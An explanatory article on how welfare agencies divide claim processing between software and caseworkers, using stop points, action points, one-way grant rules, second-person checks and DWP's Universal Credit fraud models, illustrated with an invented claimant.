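# Human checks in automated benefit decisions: partial automation, manual completion and second-person verification

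## How a benefit claim becomes a decision

Public agencies pay social benefits to parents, tenants on low incomes, people who are ill or out of work, and others who meet conditions set by law. For every claim, the agency has to establish whether the person meets the conditions and how much to pay. Agencies handle so many claims that they automated much of this work long ago. Software now processes some claims from arrival to payment without staff involvement. It processes others only partway, and a member of staff finishes them. For certain decisions, a second member of staff has to approve the result. Agencies differ in which steps they leave to staff, and people disagree about whether an agency should deliberately keep a person in the process even where software could handle the claim alone.

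Weitzenboeck writes in *Simplification of Administrative Procedures through Fully Automated Decision-Making* (2021) that Norway had fully automated its housing benefit by the early 1970s. Sweden's child allowance, a fixed sum for every child under 16, has run automatically since 1979, according to Enqvist's *Striking the Balance* (2023).

### One claim, step by step

Amina, an invented claimant, lives with her daughter in a flat she rents for 900 a month. She earns 1,800 a month from a part-time job. In her country, also invented, a household that rents its home and earns under 3,000 a month can get a housing allowance. The allowance is 70 per cent of the rent, minus 20 per cent of any earnings above 1,500.

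The first step is receiving the claim. Amina fills in a form online and attaches her lease and two payslips. Software can accept the form at any hour, reject it if a required field is empty, and prepare the attachments. At Kela, Finland's social insurance agency, software identifies the type of each attachment, converts the file and turns the page the right way up before a benefit specialist opens it. Some benefits hardly need this step, such as Norway's automated child benefit, which works proactively from national data. *Can Computers Automate Welfare?* (Larsson and Haldar, 2021) examines that benefit and discusses the concern that such systems make welfare less accessible to some citizens.

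Registration opens a case and matches it to the right person. If a claim is attached to the file of someone else with the same name, it will be assessed using that person's income. Several American states therefore keep a "master person index", a database with one record per applicant that links to every programme the person applies for, as Digital Government Hub's *Implementing Benefits Eligibility + Enrollment Systems* (2025) explains.

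Next the agency establishes who lives in the flat, what the rent is and what Amina earns. Software can query a population register or a wage database and compare the results with the form. American states, for instance, check earnings against the Work Number, a commercial database of employment and income. If every figure matches, the facts are settled within seconds. But some facts don't fit the form's fields. Suppose Amina adds in a comment box that her brother sleeps on the sofa some weeks. A caseworker (the member of staff who handles a claim and may decide it; some agencies say agent, operator or case handler) can ring her and ask what "some weeks" means. A program that accepts only a whole number of residents cannot use the remark. Enqvist distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. The data must be true, and they must also have a structure that the software can process. That structure matters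 much less when a person is weighing the evidence.

Agencies commonly test eligibility with a rule engine, which is software that applies eligibility rules, written in advance, to the facts of a claim. Amina qualifies if she rents her home and her household earns under 3,000. The engine can also calculate the amount. It takes 70 per cent of 900, which is 630, and subtracts 20 per cent of the 300 she earns above the threshold, which is 60. Her allowance is 570 a month.

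Deciding is a separate act from calculating, even when it happens a fraction of a second later. It turns the 570 from a number in a database into a legally binding ruling about one named person, which is roughly how Roehl (2023), in *Automated decision-making and good administration*, defines an administrative decision. A decision that refuses, reduces, stops or reclaims a benefit is an adverse decision.

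Agencies find notification and payment the easiest steps to automate. Software fills in the letter, sends it and triggers the payment. Kela states in each automated decision that it was made automatically, and explains how to appeal and where to find more information. Amina's file then stays open, because her pay and rent will change and the agency will review her allowance. Schartum points out in *From Facts to Decision Data* that the output of one case can become an input to the next, so another agency may later treat "receives housing allowance" as a plain fact about her.

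### What kind of software

"Automation" covers programs that have little in common. *Getting people involved in welfare automation*, from AUTO-WELF, a research project in eight European countries, describes programs ranging from static decision trees to language models and predictive risk scores. Each kind fails in its own way, so a person checking the result needs to know which failures to look for.

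A rule engine consists of if–then statements written by people. Enqvist stresses that such systems are deterministic, meaning the same facts always produce the same result. If the engine refuses Amina's claim, a competent person can in principle trace the refusal to a particular rule and fact.

A software robot does clerical work inside existing systems, such as copying Amina's wage figure from a tax database into the benefit system. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025) covers such robots in SNAP, the American food assistance programme. It defines the technique, robotic process automation, as using bots to carry out set tasks in an existing system with structured inputs and rules that leave no discretion. One robot in New Mexico registers applications from people already in the eligibility system, and an employee registers the rest. Robots typically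 fail by copying a figure from the wrong box after someone redesigns a screen.

Robots and rule engines overlap more than the definitions suggest. AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden’s cities embrace automation of welfare* describes a robot in the town of Trelleborg that fetches data and also applies rules to approve or reject applications for financial aid.

A machine-learning model works from patterns in past cases. Given Amina's claim, it might return a score of 0.8, meaning that claims resembling hers often turned out to contain an error. The score is based on other people's claims, so it doesn't establish whether hers contains an error. Swedish social insurance uses machine learning mainly for supporting jobs such as fraud detection and guidance to staff. In 2023, Enqvist knew of no Swedish public agency that used it to make formal, fully automated decisions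 about citizens. Kela rules out machine learning for automated decisions.

A language model is a machine-learning model trained on large amounts of text. It can extract the rent and the tenants' names from Amina's lease and write a short summary, whatever the lease's layout, which a rule engine cannot do. But it may also return the deposit instead of the rent, and the wrong figure will look just as tidy as the right one. Agencies often have a person check the output of tools that interpret text. At Kela, a person always checks a machine translation before anyone uses it in a decision.

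American federal policy reflects the same distinctions. States must notify the USDA Food and Nutrition Service of a major change if they use robots for the tasks it lists. They need approval before using artificial intelligence, on the grounds that such tools may introduce bias or errors into eligibility determinations.

### Four ways to divide the work

Roehl places automated decisions on a scale. At one end, software gathers data and presents it to an official. Further along, it also suggests a decision, and at the far end it decides without the official's involvement. The scale describes a single decision well, but an agency with many claims can handle some differently from others, so it is useful to distinguish four arrangements.

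**A person decides with software support.** A caseworker opens Amina's claim, looks at the data the software has fetched, sees a suggested 570 and decides. She may override the software, meaning she replaces its result with a different one. According to Digital Government Hub, American systems for joint applications to several programmes largely work this way, with a rule engine making an initial determination and a caseworker reviewing it for the final one. The known hazard is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking or to miss what it fails to flag.

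**Software prepares and a person completes.** The software handles the case except for defined steps, which it leaves to a caseworker. In Georgia, a robot fills in certain SNAP renewals and flags mismatches between the form and the existing record. A state employee then reviews the case and renews the benefit. In Amina's case, the software would prepare everything, and a caseworker would only need to confirm that her household has two people. Sweden handles sickness benefit in a similar way because the agency concluded that it could not automate the assessment of a person's capacity to work.

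**Software decides some cases and refers the rest.** Suppose Amina's payslips show 1,800 and the wage register shows 2,100. The agency has set a stop point, a condition under which the software halts and passes the case to a person. In this invented country, it is any gap above 100. The caseworker then receives an action point (*aksjonspunkt* at the Norwegian welfare agency), the single question they must answer in a stopped case. Here, they must decide which income figure is right. Manual completion means resolving what the software could not, so that the case can go on to a decision. If the figures had matched, nobody would have seen the claim. In Sweden's dental care subsidy, software makes the decision in about 99 per cent of cases. Trelleborg divides the work by stage. First-time applicants meet a caseworker in person, and the robot then handles the monthly renewals they file online.

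**Software decides every claim.** No caseworker is available to take over, and even a claim that does not fit the software's rules gets an automated decision. This arrangement is rarer than the term "full automation" suggests. Enqvist reports that the Swedish agency does not decide all cases this way for any benefit, because all its systems can interrupt themselves, for instance when data are missing.

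In partial automation, software does some steps of a case and a person must do at least one other before the decision takes effect. In end-to-end automation, no person acts on the claim between its arrival and the decision or payment. (The law has its own test for a "solely automated" decision.) Both terms describe how an individual case is processed, so a benefit under the third arrangement can have cases of both kinds. Amina's claim is automated end to end if her figures match and partly automated if they do not.

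Fully automated decisions can be denials as well as awards. Kela's list of automated decisions includes awards of child benefit and the maternity grant. It also includes the denial of social assistance to a customer who has not submitted bank statements, if nothing else in the case prevents automated processing.

The person can also act first and the software last. *Automated decision-making*, by the Finnish pension insurer Ilmarinen, sets out the Finnish rule that software may decide a matter if it needs no case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already done that consideration. For example, a caseworker could settle the question of Amina's brother on Monday, and the software could issue the decision on Tuesday.

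An agency can add second-person verification, also known as the four-eyes principle or two-step control, to any claim a caseworker has worked on. Another member of staff, the approver, then has to approve the decision before it takes effect.

### What can go wrong, and how often

The possible errors would affect Amina very differently. A wrongful refusal leaves her without 570 a month, and she may accept it unless she knows the rules. An underpayment is harder to notice because she still receives money, and only someone who redoes the calculation would see that it is too low. An overpayment doesn't seem like an error to her until the agency finds it and asks for the money back, by which time she has spent it on rent. Software can start that recovery too. Kela automatically generates a proposal to recover student aid when a student's income passes the annual limit. A correct decision can also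 arrive too late, after the landlord has lost patience. Delay matters here because human checks take time, and a queue for a caseworker can harm people whose claims were straightforward.

How many claimants an error affects depends mostly on where it occurs. Suppose a caseworker types Amina's income as 2,800 instead of 1,800. Her allowance falls from 570 to 370 a month, but the error affects only her because each claimant's income is entered separately. If a programmer instead enters the earnings threshold as 1,400 when the law says 1,500, Amina gets 550 and loses only 20 a month. But every other household that earns more than 1,500 also loses 20 a month, because the engine applies the same wrong rule to each of them. With 40,000 such households, the shortfall is 800,000 a month. Weitzenboeck found that Norwegian lawmakers cited equal treatment, along with efficiency and fewer errors, as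 a main reason to automate decisions fully, but applying a rule equally also repeats any error in it.

This has happened on a large scale. In 2023, American states resumed checks on who still qualified for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and for CHIP, its counterpart for children. Systems in 29 states were found to be testing the eligibility of whole households when they should have tested each person. Digital Government Hub reports that hundreds of thousands of children wrongly lost their CHIP cover, and that adults on Medicaid lost theirs too. Such errors can occur without anyone being careless. The same publication cites the legal scholar Danielle Citron's 2008 warning that programmers routinely change the substance of rules when they turn them into code.

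Caseworkers who all learned from the same faulty manual will repeat its error as consistently as software does. A wrong rule in software is also easier to fix than a thousand unrelated mistakes, because the agency can correct it once and recalculate every affected case, if it kept the data. But somebody has to find the error first, and it is hard to spot in individual cases. A caseworker who opens Amina's file sees an allowance of 550 against a rent of 900, which looks reasonable. To catch the error, she would have to calculate the allowance herself from the text of the law.

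## Where the software stops and hands the case to a person

A caseworker can correct only the claims that reach her. Amina's allowance of 550 was 20 too low because a programmer had entered the wrong threshold. Her figures matched, so the software did not halt, and her claim would never have reached a caseworker. The errors a human check can catch therefore depend first on where the agency has set the software to stop.

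A condition counts as a stop point if the software can test for it, the claim halts when the condition holds, and a member of staff must act before the claim can continue. Several common arrangements look similar but don't meet all three requirements. An on-screen warning doesn't halt the claim if the payment goes out anyway. A claim waiting for the claimant to send a payslip has halted, but it isn't waiting for staff to act. Auditors who sample last year's payments do review cases, but only after the money has been paid.

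### What makes the software stop

The simplest trigger is a missing or unreadable document. Software can detect an empty field or a scan with no legible text, though it is much worse at detecting that a legible payslip belongs to someone else. Agencies handle missing information differently. The Swedish systems that Enqvist describes can stop when data are missing and leave the case to a caseworker. Nav, the Norwegian welfare agency, tells applicants in a notice last updated in March 2024 that it will not process an application until they have sent any documents they chose to forward later. Kela's software can deny social assistance when bank statements have not arrived.

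A case may also go to a person because its documents are complete but disagree. Scotland is moving people from two British disability benefits to its own Adult Disability Payment. Social Security Scotland explains in *Automated decision making* that its software checks the details sent by the UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) and makes the award if they meet the criteria and match. If they don't match, a caseworker handles the transfer. A mismatch may come from fraud, a new surname or a mistyped date of birth, and the comparison alone cannot show which.

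The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) began a much larger comparison of its own in October 2026, when it issued the first notice requiring banks to flag certain accounts. The flags cover benefit claimants who may have undeclared savings or may have stayed abroad longer than the rules allow. In its press release, *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive*, DWP stresses that a flag does not indicate wrongdoing and is only a basis for further enquiries.

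Some legal conditions give the software nothing to compare. The act that governs Nav permits fully automated decisions, but they cannot rest on conditions that call for judgement unless the outcome is beyond doubt. Köhler-Olsen (2024), in *Dilemmaer med å gjøre NAVs regelverk automatiseringsklart* (roughly, "dilemmas in making Nav's rules ready for automation"), illustrates the difficulty with the work assessment allowance, a benefit for people whose illness limits their ability to work. Someone who misses an agreed activity can lose the allowance for that time, but gets the money back if there were "strong welfare reasons" for the absence. A developer can try to turn that phrase into a list of reasons, such as a funeral or a child in hospital. The software can then handle the reasons on the list, but it remains uncertain whether the list is complete.

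A proposed adverse decision can also stop the software, even when the facts are complete, consistent and easy to read. For example, a parent who applies for the Scottish Child Payment gets an automatic award if she meets the criteria, but her case goes to a caseworker if she doesn't.

When the software refers a case because of a high risk score, it may have no specific discrepancy to pass on, and a score of 0.8 alone does not show the caseworker what to check. By contrast, a caseworker who receives two different wage figures knows what to settle. Nav's lump-sum grant system presents such questions to staff as action points.

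Agencies can also stop a few claims at random, which is the only trigger that does not depend on somebody having foreseen the error. If a caseworker had picked Amina's claim at random and recalculated the allowance from the text of the law, she would have found the wrong threshold and the shortfall it caused in the other 40,000 households.

Finally, the claimant can ask for a person. Nav's applicants have the right to ask a caseworker to assess their application, and Scottish parents can opt out of automatic payment of two grants and apply by hand instead. If Amina knew she had such a right, she might use it because the software has no information about her brother on the sofa.

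### Software that may grant but not refuse

Social Security Scotland uses automated decisions only where the outcome favours the claimant. For the Winter Heating Payment and the Child Winter Heating Payment, for example, the software checks the award criteria and makes the award if the person meets them all. If the person fails to meet any one of them, the software makes no decision and a caseworker takes the case.

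*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) applies the same idea to emergency aid. It proposes software for deciding which households get help first, and allows the software to build "a queue for human review" but not to reject anyone. Nowak has trained the system only on an invented population, so the paper describes the rule's design but does not show how it performs. The design would also leave people at the end of the queue with nothing if the money ran out before their turn, even though nobody had rejected them.

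The argument for a one-way rule is that a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong payment. A household wrongly refused a heating payment may spend the winter in a cold flat and may never find out that the refusal was a mistake, whereas a household paid by mistake may have to return the money later. The rule directs staff time to the cases where a claimant stands to lose something.

A one-way rule still protects claimants less than it seems to. The software granted Amina's claim but wrongly gave her 550, so the rule would have let the error through. It also lets through overpayments, which later become debts. The software can also in effect refuse a claim by doing nothing. For two of Scotland's Best Start Grants, it first looks for a current award of Scottish Child Payment. If it finds none, it does nothing more, and the parent has to apply manually. A caseworker will deal with that application,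 but a parent who has never heard of the grant won't apply.

Nav departs from the one-way rule by letting its system refuse some applications. Its notice, which covers child benefit, unemployment benefit, retirement pensions and several other payments, says that when someone doesn't qualify, the system "will sometimes deny your application, entirely or partly". In other cases it alerts a caseworker. Applicants have the right to an explanation, to express their view and to appeal. After an automated refusal in Norway, the claimant has to object, whereas in Scotland a caseworker looks at an unmet criterion without the claimant doing anything.

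Even within Nav, one team set a stricter limit on what the software could do. Köhler-Olsen followed a meeting of developers, lawyers, designers, managers and practitioners who were building a system for the work assessment allowance. They had to decide whether the software or a caseworker should open a case for stopping the benefit when a recipient seemed to have missed an activity. Nobody proposed that the software itself should stop the payments.

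The team still chose to have a caseworker start the process. It concluded that an automatic start could not guarantee the person a sound procedure, and it could not be sure that such a start would always be beyond doubt. Members also raised the question of whether a machine should ever start a process that could end in a sanction. Breaking "strong welfare reasons" into a checklist amounts to interpreting the law, and they were unsure whether a development team had the authority to do that or should refer it to the directorate or even the ministry. They felt they did not have time to refer it.

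### When a referral is worth its cost

Every stop uses staff time and makes a claimant wait, so an agency cannot stop every case. It has to weigh that time and delay against the expected harm of letting the automated result stand. This is p × H, where p is the chance that the result is wrong and H is the total harm the error would do to everyone it affects.

If it refers the case, it pays r, the cost of the review including the delay. The reviewer corrects a wrong result with probability d, so an error survives the review with probability p × (1 − d). The expected cost is then r + p × (1 − d) × C. This is lower than p × C, and the referral worth making, when

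p × d × C > r

In an invented example, a review costs 40, reviewers correct 80 per cent of the wrong results they see, and an error costs 1,000. The agency should refer a claim to a reviewer when the probability that the result is wrong is above 5 per cent (40 ÷ (0.8 × 1,000)). If a wrongful refusal costs 4,000, because it can lead to rent arrears and an appeal, the threshold for refusals falls to 1.25 per cent, while the threshold for awards stays at 5 per cent.

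So the formula supports treating refusals more cautiously, but it doesn't support a one-way rule. Where a refusal depends on a plain fact, such as a child's date of birth, p might be 0.1 per cent. With the same r and d, the error would have to cost at least 50,000 to justify the cost of a review. On these terms, Nav is right to automate some refusals. Anyone who wants a person involved in every refusal needs a different argument, for instance that people are owed a hearing before the state turns them down, or that agencies are too confident in their estimates of p.

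The result also depends on d. If reviewers correct only one wrong result in five, the threshold rises from 5 to 20 per cent, and most of the referrals that looked worthwhile no longer are. Agencies should measure how often caseworkers notice mistakes rather than assume a figure like 0.8.

The formula also omits the errors that reviewers introduce. If a reviewer makes 1 in every 100 correct results wrong, and each of these errors also costs 1,000, the threshold rises from 5 to about 6.2 per cent. The value of r is not fixed either, because each extra referral lengthens the queue for the other cases.

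A bigger difficulty is that agencies often don't know p. The programmer who entered 1,400 instead of 1,500 would have put the chance of an error in Amina's case close to zero, when the result was certain to be wrong. Checking random samples helps because it lets the agency estimate p. It is also worth more than the formula suggests, since one case can expose a fault that affects thousands of others.

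Because the formula adds everyone's costs together, an agency could minimise the total with a rule that sends mostly older people, or mostly foreigners, through unnecessary reviews. British experience with risk scores shows that this is a real problem.

### The Universal Credit advances model

Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) puts overpayments at 8.5 per cent of Universal Credit spending in 2025–26, down from 9.7 per cent a year earlier. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) estimates that most of this is fraud, so it has good reason to check some claims more closely.

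People who need money before their first regular payment can ask for an advance, which they repay later. DWP once required all applicants to attend an interview first. Eighteen months after applications moved online, the public auditor reported 100,000 suspected fraudulent requests worth between £98 million and £147 million (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). Since May 2022, a machine-learning model has helped DWP screen requests before it pays.

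*Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record published by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) in December 2025, describes the handover. The model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent and sends high-risk requests to an employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines them. The employee is not shown the risk rating or told that the model made the referral. DWP also mixes in control cases so that staff cannot assume every request they see is suspect. These measures are a sensible guard against automation bias, but they also give the reviewer no hint about what to look for.

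A person decides the requests for an advance that the model flags. DWP says a person always decides, but it also compares payment times for flagged requests with those for requests "approved automatically". In effect, an advance can be paid without human review, but only a person can decline one.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) tests whether its model flags the right requests by also sending staff a random sample that includes requests the model rated low-risk. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP's fairness assessment for the year to March 2025, reports that staff confirmed fraud 2.9 times as often among high-risk requests as in the random sample. The model is clearly better than chance, but this ratio alone doesn't show how many flagged requests are legitimate. If staff found fraud in 1 per cent of the random sample, about 97 of every 100 flagged requests would be legitimate,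 compared with about 42 if they found it in 20 per cent. DWP also counts a referral as correct when an employee declines the advance, so a wrongful refusal makes the model look more accurate.

The direct savings are small. In a letter to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, DWP put them at less than £5 million over three years, from around 7,000 flagged requests that staff had rejected. It paid out £800 million in advances in 2024–25 alone. DWP also said in the letter that wider improvements to its controls had indirectly prevented considerably more fraud. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall's sister publication that the figures raised doubts about whether the tool was proportionate.

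By division, each rejection saved at most about £700. If a review cost £40, including the delay, more than about 6 in 100 referrals would have to end in a correct rejection for the savings to exceed the cost of the reviews. Outsiders cannot check whether they do, because DWP withholds the scale of the model's use.

The fairness assessment compares how often the model referred people in different groups and how often staff then declined the advance. A value of 1 means that a group was as likely as the comparison group to be referred or declined.

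| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Did not report one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The referral ratio for people over 65 was 49, but they made up only 0.1 per cent of the requests, and DWP advises caution with the ratio.

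Suppose the model refers 10 of every 1,000 requests from people aged 35 to 44, and half of those referrals are correct, so five legitimate claimants face a review. At the published ratios, the model would refer 28 of every 1,000 requests from people aged 55 to 65, about 8 of them correctly. About 20 legitimate claimants in that group would then face a review, roughly four times as many.

DWP looks for consistency between the two ratios. If the model refers a group more often and those referrals are also correct more often, the department takes this as a sign that the model is following the real pattern of fraud. Young claimants pass that test, while older claimants and non-UK nationals do not. Couples pass because both their ratios are below 1, even though a referral of a couple was only about a quarter as likely to be correct as a referral of a single person.

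The department concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination or unfair treatment. It noted that a person reviews every flagged request and that legitimate claimants whom the model flagged typically waited one day longer for their money. It also promised to retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) described older claimants and non-UK nationals as "over-referred".

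The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens living in the UK, examined classified information about the model and reached a more favourable conclusion. In *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), it accepted that nationality "or similar" was not a risk factor and took no further action. This is compatible with the ratio of 2.27, because a model that doesn't use group membership can still refer one group far more often if its members tend to share other features that the model uses.

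The more basic limitation is that DWP had enough data to test only one of the nine legally protected characteristics, age, because too few flagged claimants had answered the optional equality questions. Amnesty International, in evidence that Trendall quotes, argued that the department may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination. Computer Weekly's *DWP accused of shielding AI deployments from public scrutiny* reports that Big Brother Watch, a privacy campaign group, wants DWP to pause any model with unexplained disparities. DWP replied that its staff make all decisions on entitlement and payment, but the campaigners were also objecting to which claimants the models flag.

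### Choosing claims for case review

DWP's Targeted Case Reviews cover Universal Credit claims already in payment, so the software suggests which claims a person should reopen rather than halting a pending decision. The programme began in February 2022 with seven staff. By early 2025 it also had around 2,600 agents from a private contractor and had reviewed 1.15 million claims. The National Audit Office reports estimated savings of £581 million by March 2025, or roughly £500 a review. In financial terms alone, this record is much stronger than the advances model's.

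The targeting has been less successful. In 2024–25 reviewers found that 20 per cent of the claims they checked were incorrect, while DWP had expected 24 per cent. The random sample of claims that DWP draws for its annual statistics also had an error rate of 24 per cent. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the department would have found more incorrect claims by choosing which ones to check at random.

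DWP reasonably objects that the two figures are hard to compare. The random sample counts any payment wrong by 10p or more, whereas the case reviews look for larger errors. A programme that ignores trivial mistakes could find errors in a smaller share of cases and still save more money. Even so, reviewers found nothing wrong with the claims of four in five people they checked.

In November 2026 DWP confirmed that it was trialling a machine-learning model to help choose which Universal Credit claims to review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. DWP's permanent secretary, Sarah Healey, said the model was a way for officials to set priorities and that the department would consider alternatives if it performed poorly. Some of the selection criteria will stay confidential. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, responded that earlier DWP tools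 had disproportionately flagged older, disabled and non-UK claimants. DWP replied, as it had about advances, that a member of staff will always make the decision.

The best argument for the new model is that better targeting would help claimants as well as the Treasury. At a hit rate of 20 per cent, DWP has to review 100 claims to find 20 errors, so 80 people are reviewed unnecessarily. At 40 per cent, it would find the same 20 errors in 50 reviews, and 30 people would be reviewed unnecessarily. To judge whether the model succeeds, DWP would need to publish the model's hit rate next to that of a random sample that uses the same definition of an error, and break both down by group.

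### The burden of being selected

DWP's replies all rely on the fact that a person makes the decision. But a claimant bears much of the burden of a review before anyone decides anything. *Targeted Case Reviews* (Tomlinson, Kasoulide and colleagues, 2023) points out that even a review that leaves someone's benefit unchanged, or raises it, is likely to cause some distress, because people depend on the money. A review also means extra administrative work for claimants, many of them vulnerable. Someone who doesn't respond, perhaps because they never opened the message, can be referred on suspicion of fraud.

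*Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026), the first empirical study of the programme, draws on interviews with 22 claimants who had been through a review. It raises serious doubts about whether DWP can keep the process fair at this scale, though the sample is too small to show how common bad experiences are.

Some claimants have lost their income while waiting for a check. *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025) describes a separate DWP unit, the Risk Review Team, which follows up mismatches between records. In January 2022 the MP Kate Osamor told Parliament about 29 constituents, many of them single mothers from Bulgaria, whose benefits DWP had suspended pending such a review. Figures she later obtained showed that DWP had suspended 177,638 claims in total and reinstated 7,221 of them. The totals don't separate the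 remaining claims that were fraudulent from those of people who gave up or could not produce the right papers.

All of this belongs in r. In the invented example, a review cost 40. If the claimant's lost time, worry and late payment are valued at 60, r is 100, and the threshold for referral rises from 5 to 12.5 per cent. An agency that counts only its own staff time will therefore stop too many claims. Promising human involvement does not correct this, because the human review is itself what burdens a claimant whose award was right all along. Welfare advisers on the forum rightsnet titled a thread *'There will always be a human intervention'*, quoting such a promise from a heavily redacted DWP assessment of its case reviews.

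## How a caseworker completes a partly automated case

When Nav's software stops a claim, the caseworker may only have to read one document or answer one question before the software finishes the case. Nav's lump-sum grant (*engangsstønad*) works this way. It is a one-off payment, mostly for new mothers who haven't earned enough to qualify for parental benefit, and it came to 83,140 kroner in 2019. Kristin Jacobsen, who as product owner at Nav was responsible for what the software should do, explained the system to university students in *Automatisering av saksbehandling av engangsstønad* (2019; roughly, "automating the processing of the lump-sum grant").

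About 10,000 people apply for the grant each year. Some are students, and others have little or no paid work or came to Norway as refugees. Until February 2018, a caseworker handled their claims almost entirely by hand. She opened the application in an archive, checked every condition, decided the claim and started the payment. The case system held only a reference to the application, so it had no data to process.

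The new system establishes the facts, applies the law to them, makes the decision, and sends the letter and the payment, always in that order. It creates a task for a caseworker only when it cannot continue.

### Three claims for the same grant

Sara, one of Jacobsen's examples, has had her baby and has no job. She applies from her phone. The software checks whether the child is in the population register, whether Sara has the right to live in Norway, and whether Nav has already paid her for the same child. It also checks that she lived in Norway for the 12 months before the birth, plans to stay for the next 12, and has applied before the child is six months old. She meets every condition and gets her answer within two minutes, without a caseworker seeing the claim.

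Lise is a student whose baby is due in a month. The population register has no record of a birth that hasn't happened yet, so she attaches her maternity health card to her claim. In a case like this, a caseworker opens the card, checks the due date and confirms it. The software then makes the decision. Jacobsen calls this kind of work "the solution's eyes", because the caseworker reads what the software cannot.

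A third kind of claim stops over membership of the national insurance scheme, which the grant requires. Norway has no register of members, only a register of exceptions. The status of people in that register is usually easy to determine. For everyone else, Nav relies on indirect signs such as citizenship, address, income in Norway and ties to someone who lives there. These signs may conflict for an applicant who moved to Norway last year and has no income of her own, but whose husband works in Oslo. If they do, the claim stops and a caseworker has to judge whether she is a member. A second member of staff then checks the case, because the caseworker assessed the facts manually.

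According to Jacobsen, most claims took Lise's route, so in 2019 a grant that Nav could award in two minutes still usually needed a member of staff. An earlier version of the lecture, Jacobsen's *Automatisering av saksbehandling av engangsstønad* (2018), lists an electronic due-date certificate among the hoped-for improvements. If the health service sent the due date as data, claims like Lise's could go through as quickly as Sara's, but nobody would look at the document.

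The share of Nav's work that now runs without staff is less clear. Alsos, Strand and Volckmar-Eeg (2024) studied three larger benefits in *Rettssikkerhet for personer med kombinasjonsinntekter* ("legal protection for people with combined incomes") and report that the systems make many decisions automatically, but they give no percentage. An annex to a 2025–26 report published by Stortinget, Norway's parliament, warns that complex rules can keep the automated share too low and force Nav to set up manual processes. The government has appointed a committee to review the National Insurance Act, which predates the need to write rules with automation in mind.

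### One question instead of the whole case

Nav's design rule is that the caseworker should resolve the action point and not assess the whole case. This saves time, because confirming a due date is quicker than reading a file. It also makes decisions more uniform, because the same code applies the law and produces the letter once the caseworker has answered, though two caseworkers may still disagree about whether someone is a member of the national insurance scheme. Jacobsen also expected Nav to need fewer staff, with more specialised skills for the cases that still required manual work. These were expected gains, and she gives no figures comparing errors or waiting times before and after the change.

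The disadvantage is that a caseworker is less likely to notice a problem that nobody asked her about. For example, in the version of Amina's claim where her payslips show 1,800 and the wage register shows 2,100, the caseworker handling the action point finds that the register is right. The engine then takes 20 per cent of the 600 Amina earns above the threshold, subtracts it from 630 and awards her 510.

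The caseworker answered the question correctly, but she had no reason to open the comment box in which Amina mentioned her brother. If he counts as a member of the household and earns 1,200, their joint income is 3,300, which is above the limit of 3,000, so Amina isn't entitled to the allowance. A caseworker who had read the whole claim might have rung her to ask about him. The overlooked fact could just as easily have been in Amina's favour, such as a new lease with a higher rent.

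Reading everything takes a lot of staff time, however. Suppose an action point takes 5 minutes and a full review takes 30, and that 2 in every 100 stopped claims contain some other error, half of which a full review finds. For 1,000 stopped claims, full reviews would take an extra 417 hours and find 10 errors, or about 42 hours per error. That is a poor use of time if the typical error is 20 a month, but it might be worthwhile if the typical error is a wrongful refusal.

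If other errors were common, say in 20 of every 100 stopped claims, a full review would take only about 4 hours per error found. Errors may be this common for some benefits, because a claim complicated enough to stop for one reason may well be complicated in other ways. An agency should measure the error rate among its stopped claims before it tells staff to look only at the action point. It could also show the caseworker the claimant's comments next to the question.

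### Overrides and stop statistics

Some claims don't fit the software's questions at all. The law on the grant also covers, for example, adoptions and fathers who take over a child's care after the mother dies. By Jacobsen's estimate, births account for 99.9 per cent of applications, which leaves about ten others a year. Programming every variant for so few people would be hard to justify.

The system lets a caseworker override the software so that Nav can handle even very rare cases. Nav wants staff to do this as little as possible, and every override sends the case to a second member of staff. This caution makes sense because a caseworker who overrides the software can again judge the case as a whole, and may then treat similar people differently.

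Nav also uses the stops to improve the system. The team looks at where action points arise, where caseworkers get stuck and whether they override the software too often in certain situations, then decides what to change first. If half of all stops came from one type of document, Nav would have good reason to get that information as data instead. Frequent overrides of the same result might point to a badly coded rule.

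These statistics cannot show errors in claims that never stopped. Amina lost 20 a month to a wrong threshold, but the team would have seen only that her claim went through smoothly.

### What Nav's caseworkers told researchers

Alsos and colleagues, from the Norwegian research institute Fafo, studied how this way of working affects people with mixed incomes, such as a part-time office worker who is also a self-employed musician. The rules for this group are complicated, and the software often can't complete their claims.

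In 2023 the researchers interviewed 51 Nav employees, including 29 in units that decide parental benefit, sickness benefit and care benefit, which mainly goes to parents of seriously ill children. Another 13 worked in contact centres and 9 in management units. The researchers also interviewed six people with mixed incomes and four organisations, and watched claimants fill in a test application. Nav funded the study and selected the units. At the time, it was in the middle of a difficult changeover to a new sickness benefit system, so it may since have solved some of the problems staff described.

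All three benefits use the same rules for mixed incomes, but Nav built the systems differently.

| Benefit | When the software refers a case | What happens next | Claims with mixed incomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parental benefit | When it gets stuck at a point in a fixed sequence | The caseworker resolves the point and the software continues | Software completes some of them |
| Care benefit | When it gets stuck | The caseworker answers and the software continues, perhaps to another stop | A caseworker has to handle them |
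| Sickness benefit | After it has assessed everything it can | The caseworker finishes by hand any case that leaves the system | A caseworker has to handle them |

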